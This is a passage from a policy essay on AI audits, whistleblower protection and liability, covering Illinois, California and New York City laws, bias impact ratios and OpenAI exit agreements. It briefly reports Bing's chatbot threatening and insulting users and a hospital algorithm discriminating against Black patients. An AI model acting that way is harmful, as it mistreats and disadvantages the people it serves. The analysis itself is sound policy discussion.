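Journalists investigating welfare fraud software have needed much more than a developer's description. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an investigation of a model that Rotterdam had used until 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture had built the first version. The reporters obtained the model, its training data and its user manuals from the city, then varied the details of imaginary claimants to see how the scores changed. Being a woman, having children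 and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. The model was a collection of decision trees, so neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models would have required Accenture to disclose anything about it.

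## Third-party audits: safety frameworks and bias tests

In a third-party audit, someone independent of a company checks the company or its system against a stated standard. The reporters who tested Rotterdam's fraud model did much of this work. Arnold and Toner counted audits among the measures both camps already supported, because AI companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework".

Audits can differ greatly, and five parts of their design matter most: what the auditor examines (the object), what counts as good enough (the standard), what the auditor may see (access), who chooses and pays the auditor (independence), and what follows from a bad result (the consequence). *Outsider Oversight*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu and colleagues (2022), compared audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health, and found that their designs varied widely. It concluded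 that audits alone were unlikely to hold anyone accountable for AI unless lawmakers got such details right.

Illinois will require audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028. In September 2026, California passed AB 1405 and SB 813, which regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023.

| Part | Illinois, SB 315 | California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | New York City, Local Law 144 |
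|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A large frontier developer's safety procedures | Controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law on any AI system | The results of a hiring or promotion tool |
| Standard | The act and the developer's own framework | The relevant state law and recognised industry standards | A formula, with no pass mark |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, under security restrictions | No right of access, but the auditor must report any gaps | Selections or scores by sex and ethnicity |
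| Independence | No financial interest in either direction; the fee can't depend on the result | Similar rules, plus limits on auditing one's own work or a recent employer | No part in making, selling or using the tool |
| Consequence | Published summary; fines for skipping the audit or breaking the framework | The auditor can lose its registration | Published summary; fines for skipping the audit but not for a bad result |

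### A company's own promises as the standard

Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers, as the National Law Review notes. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act. In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, that section requires the developer to produce transparency reports and summaries of risk, and to "write, implement, comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Much of the standard the auditor applies is therefore a document that the company wrote.

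The act lists the topics a framework must cover, such as danger thresholds and safeguards, but lets the company decide how strict to be. For example, a framework might promise that five biologists will spend two weeks trying to get a new model to help them make a pathogen, and that a senior manager will review their findings before release. The auditor would check that the biologists did the work and that the manager read the results. If the company had promised only one biologist for one afternoon, the auditor could still find that it had complied.

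This is still better than trusting the company. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier safety and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. If a developer skipped a promised test to meet a launch date, the report would have to describe and explain this. A lead auditor signs the findings, so at least one person outside the company has a reason to be careful.

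The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send the redacted report to the state. The audit provisions don't require it to give the state the unredacted report. But another part of the act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

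A developer that fails to get an audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to another summary by the National Law Review (2026). Every company with this duty has annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. A critical audit report doesn't prevent a developer from releasing its model.

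This audit covers discrimination only if the company includes it in its framework. An auditor who noticed that the model gave worse answers to people writing in African-American English would have no duty to report it, because under the act auditors assess the company against its plans for catastrophic risk.

Some proposals would let auditors judge the risks themselves. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a proposal from Anthropic under which evaluators would get access to a developer's most capable models and publish their own view of the risks, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, licensed auditors would assess twice a year whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it.

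Either proposal would fix the problem of the single biologist, but neither seems likely to help the person whose job application was rejected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

### California regulates the auditors first

An earlier version of California's SB 53 included an audit requirement like Illinois's. Large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, and the Attorney General would have received the results. The requirement would have started in 2030, but legislators removed it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Legislature's 2025 analysis.

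Bills on present harms also lost their audit requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, and a bill on biased AI in health care among those whose early versions required independent audits. By July 2026, no bill with such a requirement had become law in California. This is some of the best evidence for Arnold and Toner's political argument, since legislators dropped audits from bills on both catastrophic risk and present harms.

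Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. The committee took this to mean that the state needed to decide who may audit, and under what rules, before it could require audits. The complaint was fair, even though companies that dislike audits have an obvious interest in saying that nobody is ready to do them. An employer looking for a bias audit had no official way to tell whether an auditor was competent.

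AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The definition covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, whatever the size of the model. Auditors must state what they could not examine and keep their evidence for ten years. They can't audit systems they helped to build, or assign someone who worked on the audited subject for that company within the past 12 months.

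An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can start negotiating the day after it ends. The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so a rejected applicant could look up the auditor on the register but might not learn what the auditor found.

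SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, called independent verification organizations. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop the criteria for this status by January 2028. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any company to hire one of these organizations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the identified standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

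The version that the committee analysed in July would have created a commission to write safety standards, including criteria for judging a system's risks based on the people it affects and the severity of possible harm. The final law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults civil society, labour and consumer groups "as appropriate", but they have no guaranteed place in the working groups. This is relevant to critics who worry about industry experts deciding which dangers count.

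The law's promoters presented it mainly as protection against very powerful AI. In his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney said that such systems, combined with agents, "pose real threats to humanity". But SB 813 has no compute threshold, so an organisation could earn the new status by showing that it knows how to assess welfare or hiring software. Whether any does will depend on the agency's criteria and on whether later laws create work for such auditors. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects they will, and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

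### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding.

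An auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company's procedures exist and work, so based on the published descriptions, the accord resembles the Illinois audit without the fines. It could still help in the 15 months before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, if companies use the time to find auditors and learn to work with them. The accord puts no duty on employers that screen applicants or police forces that run face searches.

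### How a bias audit works

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool, they must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

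selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The hiring filter that passed 300 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 200 of 1,000 from another has selection rates of 30 and 20 percent. The second group's impact ratio is therefore 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.67.

Under federal guidelines from 1978, US regulators generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant might still use the figure in a discrimination claim under other law.

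The city also requires ratios for combinations of sex and ethnicity. Suppose the tool assesses 2,000 people:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 130 of 500 (26%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |
| Group B | 150 of 500 (30%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Total | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 530 of 2,000 (26.5%) |

Women have an impact ratio of 0.25 ÷ 0.28, or 0.89, and so does group B. Neither ratio looks alarming, but an auditor who checked sex and ethnicity only separately would miss the lower ratio for women in group B, which is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67.

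The method is weaker when a tool gives scores and people make the selection. Under the city's rules, the audit then compares how often each group scores above the median, the middle score of everyone assessed. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people in group A and 480 of 1,000 in group B score above it. The published ratio is 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 75 are from group A and 25 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 2.5 ÷ 7.5, or 0.33. The published ratio would be calculated correctly but would give almost no information about who got an interview.

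A good ratio doesn't prove that a tool is fair or useful either. Software that picked applicants at random would usually score close to 1. The required categories also leave out age and disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still score well.

### What happened in New York

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues, tested the law from a job applicant's side during its first year. The team, which included Matias, co-author of the incident-reporting memo, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

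The other 373 employers may have complied with the law without publishing an audit. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tool fell outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can say that its recruiters consider the score alongside everything else, and an outsider cannot check. The term "null compliance" refers to this uncertainty.

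Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a strong incentive to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply. The published audits therefore can't show how much bias exists in New York hiring.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

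A system based on complaints was poorly suited to a harm that candidates rarely know about. The Comptroller's staff found more by actively looking, and they needed neither a new definition of bias nor access to anyone's source code. A city could therefore fix this part of the problem with a modest inspection team.

### Different evidence for different harms

An auditor testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen needs access to the model and people who understand biology. Red-teamers may need a version without its usual safeguards, since a determined user might get around them. They can test the model before its public release, and data on users' sex and ethnicity would not help them.

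A bias auditor can work from a spreadsheet with one row for each applicant and columns for sex, ethnicity and result, without knowing how the model works. But employers hold most of these data, which exist only after someone has used the tool on people. *Auditing Work* (Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with the New York audits, reports that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software companies. Applicants can also decline to state their ethnicity, which leaves gaps that better access to the model cannot fill.

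The two kinds of evidence overlap a little. An auditor with access to a general-purpose model can submit thousands of job applications that are identical except for the names and see whether the scores change. This test would add little to the cost of a frontier audit and could find bias before any employer bought a product built on the model. It wouldn't reveal the effect of the employer's instructions or cut-off score, so it could supplement a bias audit but not replace one. A legislature would also have to require the test, because nothing in the Illinois standard does.

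### What could carry over

Rules on independence are the easiest part for safety audits and bias audits to share. A financial stake in the result can distort a biosecurity test or an impact ratio, and AB 1405 applies the same rules to both when a company needs the audit to comply with California law. If the state later requires bias audits, it will already have a register of auditors and a way to remove bad ones, because the legislature wrote AB 1405's definition broadly enough to include those audits.

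The register falls short of the supervisory body that Arnold and Toner wanted. Their model was the board that oversees listed companies' auditors and routinely inspects audit firms. California's agency may investigate after it receives a complaint, but the people with the most reason to complain about a lenient audit often never see it.

A trained profession of auditors is a less certain benefit. Auditors of any AI system need to know how to sample records, interview staff and document their findings, so a firm could move people between safety and bias audits. But it couldn't send a specialist in pathogens to judge whether an employment test is valid. The Illinois duty probably covers only a handful of developers, while thousands of employers might need bias audits under a law like New York's. If a large profession develops, bias audits are likely to fund most of its training, and frontier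 safety audits may gain more from sharing it.

Legal protection for outside researchers would help both agendas more directly. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, company programmes that accept these reports and legally protect good-faith researchers, and a system for passing the reports to other affected companies. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous chemical advice could use the same channel as someone who finds that it ranks women lower than men. Both currently risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats if their tests break a company's terms of use.

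In 2020 a federal court in Washington held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers who planned to create fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination would not commit a federal computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. The sites could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a way to obtain data from very large platforms, but it doesn't cover most hiring software. California's two audit laws don't protect researchers who weren't hired by the company they're testing.

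Outsiders have also found problems without being hired to look for them. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces, and the company later confirmed a bias. In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane, Ryan Steed and colleagues examined audits by regulators, academics, journalists, civil society groups and consultants. Only some led to real accountability, and whether they did depended on the institutions around the audit as well as its methods. More audits therefore won't necessarily reduce harm, even if every auditor is honest.

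### Certifying paperwork

Both kinds of audit could become mere paperwork. In Illinois, an auditor could certify that a company fully complied with a weak safety framework. In New York, an auditor could correctly calculate a ratio that doesn't capture the employer's actual choices. The company could then cite a clean report in response to a complaint, which might leave the complainant worse off than if there had been no audit.

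This is more likely because companies usually choose and pay their auditors. *Outsider Oversight* therefore draws on experience in other industries. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the best experiments, on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who reported an implausible number of readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

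None of the AI audit laws in Illinois, California or New York City works this way. Investigators of advanced AI may also depend on the company for expensive access to its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI provided the credits free, and that METR's work relied on a model from the same family as those in the attack. This doesn't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI, but few organisations could have paid for the work themselves.

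A city could copy the Gujarat method for bias audits fairly easily. It could collect a fee from each employer, assign the auditor and have someone else recalculate a sample of the ratios, which should match if both use the same data. The method would be harder to apply to frontier audits, because experts can disagree about whether a safety review was serious, and random assignment achieves little if only three or four organisations can do the job and most of them have worked with the company before.

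## Whistleblower protection: which workers and which wrongs

Employees already have the access that auditors need a company to grant. An engineer may know that managers left a bad test result out of a published report, or that nobody investigated a customer's complaint about bias. Whistleblower laws try to make it safer to disclose such information, mainly by banning employers from firing or otherwise punishing people who do.

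Every whistleblower protection law specifies whom it protects, what they may disclose, who may receive the disclosure, and what they can do if the employer retaliates.

| Law | Who | Disclosing what | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General; federal authorities; managers; some colleagues | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees |
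| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, for breaches of the Illinois act | As in California, plus the state's emergency agency | None of its own, but the state's general whistleblower law applies |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None, but general labour law applies |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in every industry | Violations of law | Public bodies; managers; colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit; state penalty of up to $10,000 |
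| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees; contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; substantial and specific dangers to safety, health or national security | Federal agencies; Congress; managers | Labor Department complaint, then a lawsuit; reinstatement and double back pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees and job applicants, among others | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The employer; authorities, including the AI Office; sometimes the public | Compensation and court orders under national law |

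### SB 53's covered employees

SB 53 gives its special protection to "covered employees" of frontier developers, defined as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear. Theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so everyone who works on information security might count, but a court could also limit the term to a few members of the safety team.

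The compute threshold adds to the uncertainty. In January 2026 the Institute could identify only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, from public information. A worker at another company may not know whether its largest model passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, so she may not know whether the law protects her.

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, so the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies. On the Institute's reading, a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't be enough. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger qualifies, but the Institute still expects the threshold to discourage reports, because it is hard to estimate the casualties of something that hasn't happened.

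Covered employees may also report breaches of SB 53, as may all other employees, because section 1102.5 already protects any employee who reports a violation of law. The Institute regards this as the act's major success. An accountant who learns that a large developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk or broken its own safety framework can now report it to the Attorney General with legal protection.

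SB 53 gives whistleblowers stronger remedies than it gives injured people, who can't enforce most of the act in court. Under the text on FindLaw, a covered employee who sues must show that the protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act for requiring companies to remind employees of their rights.

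An employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her identity became known and a court found her belief sincere but without reasonable cause, she could lose her job for using a channel the law requires the company to provide. The state's penalty for retaliation, up to $10,000, is small for a large developer, so a lawsuit is the stronger deterrent.

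### The September amendments

SB 53 originally had two parts, whistleblower protections for employees and a plan for a public computing cluster, according to an early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. By July 2025 the protections also covered contractors (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections that September. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, found that dozens of lines changed between 2 and 5 September. Earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final text covered only employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in technology companies,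 had backed the broader version and told the Public Press that they regretted the change.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower text, saying that if the law protected too many people, more of them might "take advantage of this in an unfair way", and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. Wiener, the bill's author, said he couldn't recall the details of the amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. Wiener also called protecting reports about safety practices that break no law "a very bold new step". Winshell found that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways already protect such reports, and cover contractors too.

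SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. Gandhi's argument has some force against a right to go to the press, which the law does not give. A contractor who wrote confidentially to the Attorney General would expose no more trade secrets than an employee who did the same. Protecting more workers would probably produce more weak complaints, but that is a reason to give the Attorney General's office enough staff to sort them.

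The investigation overstates one defect in SB 53. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, because such a risk is by definition something that may happen. The investigation's comparison table lists the law as offering no protection before harm, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm. But those incidents determine which employees the law covers, not what they may report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy raised a better objection, telling the paper that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that the damage would be large enough.

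*More on SB 53* criticises the provisions from the opposite direction, arguing that they have serious side-effects. It also suggests that so many AI laws include such provisions because the founders of the major laboratories saw their own work as potentially catastrophic and their employees came to share that view. That would help explain why these laws protect safety specialists at laboratories rather than, say, caseworkers in benefits offices.

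### Broader protection elsewhere

Illinois's act copies California's definition of a covered employee but has no equivalent of California's rules on burden of proof and legal fees. It creates no right to sue and doesn't list retaliation among the violations it fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the act, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

The last pages of the AI act amend Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which protects an employee of any company who believes in good faith that the employer is breaking the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The danger need not involve a frontier model or a minimum number of victims. The amendment adds breaches of the new AI act to the violations covered. An Illinois employee will therefore often be better off relying on the general law than on the section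 written for AI.

New York's AI bill originally protected employees and contractors who reported AI safety risks, but legislators removed that section before passing it. According to MultiState, the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, said state labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct. He had a good case, because New York's general law protects employees and many individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Even without a whistleblower section in its AI act, New York thus protects more people than California does, although most of the largest developers are in California.

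The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend such protection nationally. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill has no compute threshold and covers breaches of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI, so a report about a discriminatory hiring tool could qualify as well as one about a biological weapon. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to make workers give up these rights.

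The EU has had a general Whistleblower Directive since 2019, and the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers self-employed contractors, people who work for suppliers, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also allows whistleblowers to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public interest is in imminent danger. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel for reports about developers of general-purpose models, which lets people answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous.

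The Directive covers only reports of breaches. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, so a company that doesn't test its hiring tool for bias before then doesn't breach them. EU equality law has its own ban on retaliation, but it isn't among the areas the Directive covers. Until December 2027, an employee who reports the tool may have to rely on data protection law or on whatever protection her own country has added.

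### A safety researcher and a tenant-screening engineer

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer in California finds that a new model gives expert-level help with releasing a pathogen. The company leaves the result out of its published risk summary and describes the danger as low.

The researcher has two grounds for a protected report. She can report the danger because her job is to assess this kind of risk, which makes her a covered employee, and an engineered pathogen could easily injure more than 50 people. She can also report the misleading summary because it violates SB 53. A sales employee who found the same result could report the summary as a violation of law, but section 1102.5 wouldn't protect a report about the danger alone. If a freelance outside tester found it, neither provision would protect her unless she could persuade a court that she was really an employee.

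Suppose an engineer in California works for a company that sells tenant-screening software to landlords. She finds that, among applicants with similar incomes and rental histories, the tool recommends 700 of 1,000 white applicants and 490 of 1,000 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.7. Her manager tells her to drop the subject because fixing the tool would delay a sale.

SB 53 doesn't protect her, because her employer isn't a frontier developer and lost flats are not a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 probably does, because state and federal law ban racial discrimination in housing. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so her report could still qualify for protection even if the company later justified the gap.

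Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against employment discrimination, also bans retaliation against people who oppose discrimination or take part in a complaint. It would protect an employee who objected that her own company's software rejected Black job applicants. It fits the engineer's case poorly because her complaint is about housing. The Fair Housing Act separately bans retaliation against people who help others exercise their housing rights, and a court might apply that ban to her case.

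The engineer's report may also lead to more action than the researcher's. California's Civil Rights Department can investigate housing discrimination and sue a company over it. The Attorney General can act on a misleading risk summary, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that he has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law. The public may never learn of the researcher's report, because the California Legislature exempted such reports from public records requests.

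Federal agencies are a less promising place to report discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump told them to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims under Title VII. These are claims that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, which is how most biased software discriminates. New York later wrote disparate impact into its own law, according to Jackson Lewis' *New York State and City Legislative Update*. The order didn't repeal the federal statute, so an employee can still have reasonable cause to report a violation, but she should choose the agency carefully.

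Most of the engineer's protection therefore comes from older law, and none comes from the frontier acts. SB 53 does add a small protection for reports of present harms. It bans frontier developers from signing contracts that would stop a covered employee from making any report protected by section 1102.5, including reports of illegal discrimination. The ban helps a safety researcher who discovers that her company's model breaks equality law, but not the engineer at the screening company.

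### Haugen and the OpenAI exit agreements

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in 2021. She gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Wall Street Journal. The documents included research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Facebook replied that she and the press had misrepresented the research.

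No law clearly banned a product that made teenagers feel worse, so Haugen's lawyers used securities law. They told the SEC that Facebook had misled investors by describing its products as safer than its own research suggested. Federal law protects such reports, and an SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent them. Her disclosures to the newspaper had much weaker protection. Under SB 53, too, an employee can report a false statement even when the underlying danger may be legal. Both routes depend on a misleading claim by the company, so they don't help an employee whose company stays silent where it has no duty to speak.

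In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. William Saunders, a former safety researcher, later told a Senate committee, "You would lose all the equity you had in the company". The agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

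OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. After press coverage, and without a court order, it released most former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and no regulation yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

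SB 53 would have solved only part of this problem. It bans contracts that prevent a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, but it doesn't expressly mention former employees or protect public criticism. A company could probably still ask a departing researcher not to criticise it in the press, as long as the agreement allowed reports to the authorities. The federal bill would do more because it expressly covers former employees. Haugen needed a lawful recipient for her documents, and Kokotajlo needed the right to speak without losing his shares, more than either needed protection from dismissal.

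### Workers and harms still without protection

In California the largest gap is for harms that are serious but lawful. A company might sell accurate face-recognition software to a police force that uses it to follow peaceful protesters. If no law bans that use, an employee who reports it has no protection under section 1102.5. The broader laws in New York and Illinois may not help either, because they cover dangers to public health or safety, and loss of privacy isn't obviously one. In 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead its Ethical AI team, after she protested the departure of Timnit Gebru, whose research paper had warned about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Google said that Mitchell had broken its rules on moving files. Whatever the reason for her firing, a paper about the faults of a lawful product doesn't disclose a violation of law.

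SB 53's whistleblower protections also exclude contractors. Winshell reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and developers hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The exclusion also covers many data workers, who label training data and review disturbing material, often for outsourcing firms in poorer countries. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content for the firm Sama in Kenya, lost his job in 2019 after he organised colleagues over pay and conditions. He later sued both Sama and Meta. SB 53 would not protect someone in his position at an AI developer's supplier, even if he noticed a dangerous output before the developer's own employees did.

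None of the three state frontier laws protects employees of organizations that deploy AI, though these employees see how the systems affect people. A police analyst may know that officers treat a face match as proof, and a benefits caseworker may notice that the same families keep losing their payments. In many places, general law protects them if they report something illegal, but it can't make their managers act on the report. Welfare agencies have ignored such warnings from their own employees.

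## Liability and limits on corporate power

An employee's warning achieves little if managers can ignore it without penalty. Some advocates therefore want to make carelessness more expensive for AI companies, or to limit how much power these companies acquire. They argue that present harms and catastrophic risk both arise because a few companies build the most widely used AI systems, rush to release them before their rivals do, and rarely pay for the damage. If they are right, limits on those companies meant to address one kind of harm would also reduce the other.

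### The common-cause argument

The Center for AI Safety endorsed the AI Now Institute's objection to liability disclaimers. AI Now thinks the main problem is the concentration of corporate power. In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now argued that only a handful of companies have the data and computing power to build large-scale AI. They wanted to require companies to show that they were not doing harm, rather than leave the public to discover it afterwards.

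Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help draft and gather signatures for the 2023 public statement on extinction risk, gave two causes of AI harm in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). First, nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended. For example, a hospital system meant to allocate care by need used past spending as a stand-in for need and so discriminated against Black patients. Second, companies compete hard and answer to few people. They thought this was why Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users, and that it would also lead companies to give much more capable systems too much autonomy. Their four remedies, which did not include liability or competition law, were public oversight of computing power and data, audits, human oversight and more money for safety research.

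Some people who worry about extinction base their argument entirely on power. They say the same few companies impose the risk on everyone else without asking, whether today's models are crude imitators of text or close to superintelligence. People who disagree about the danger could then campaign together for liability, competition enforcement and a slower pace of research. But the size of the danger affects how far a campaign should go. Someone who expects biased and unreliable software but no catastrophe may want better products and see no reason to stop companies from developing new ones.

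The argument's supporters also disagree about competition. AI Now sees too little of it, while Brauner and Chan see companies competing so hard that they skip safety checks. Both could be right about an industry with a few fierce rivals, but measures to reduce concentration could intensify the competition that worries Brauner and Chan.

### How liability changes a company's decisions

Tort law lets an injured person sue for compensation. In a negligence claim, she must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Under strict product liability, she can win without proving carelessness if a defect in the product caused the injury.

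Suppose a chatbot company could prevent ten deaths a year with a safeguard that costs $30 million. If courts award $10 million for each death, but only 20 percent of the families sue and win, the company's expected cost without the safeguard is:

10 deaths × $10 million × 20% = $20 million

A company that cared only about money would leave the safeguard out. If 40 percent of families won, the expected cost would be $40 million and the safeguard would pay for itself. Rules on evidence can therefore change a company's behaviour as much as the size of the awards can.

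Liability deters discrimination less when applicants don't know that software rejected them, because they won't sue. It deters catastrophes less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $200 billion that caused $2 trillion in damage would pay at most a tenth of it.

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller injury through a failure that could have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. Lawsuits over present harms would then help prevent catastrophes, but only when both could result from the same kind of failure.

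### Lawsuits over deaths after chatbot use

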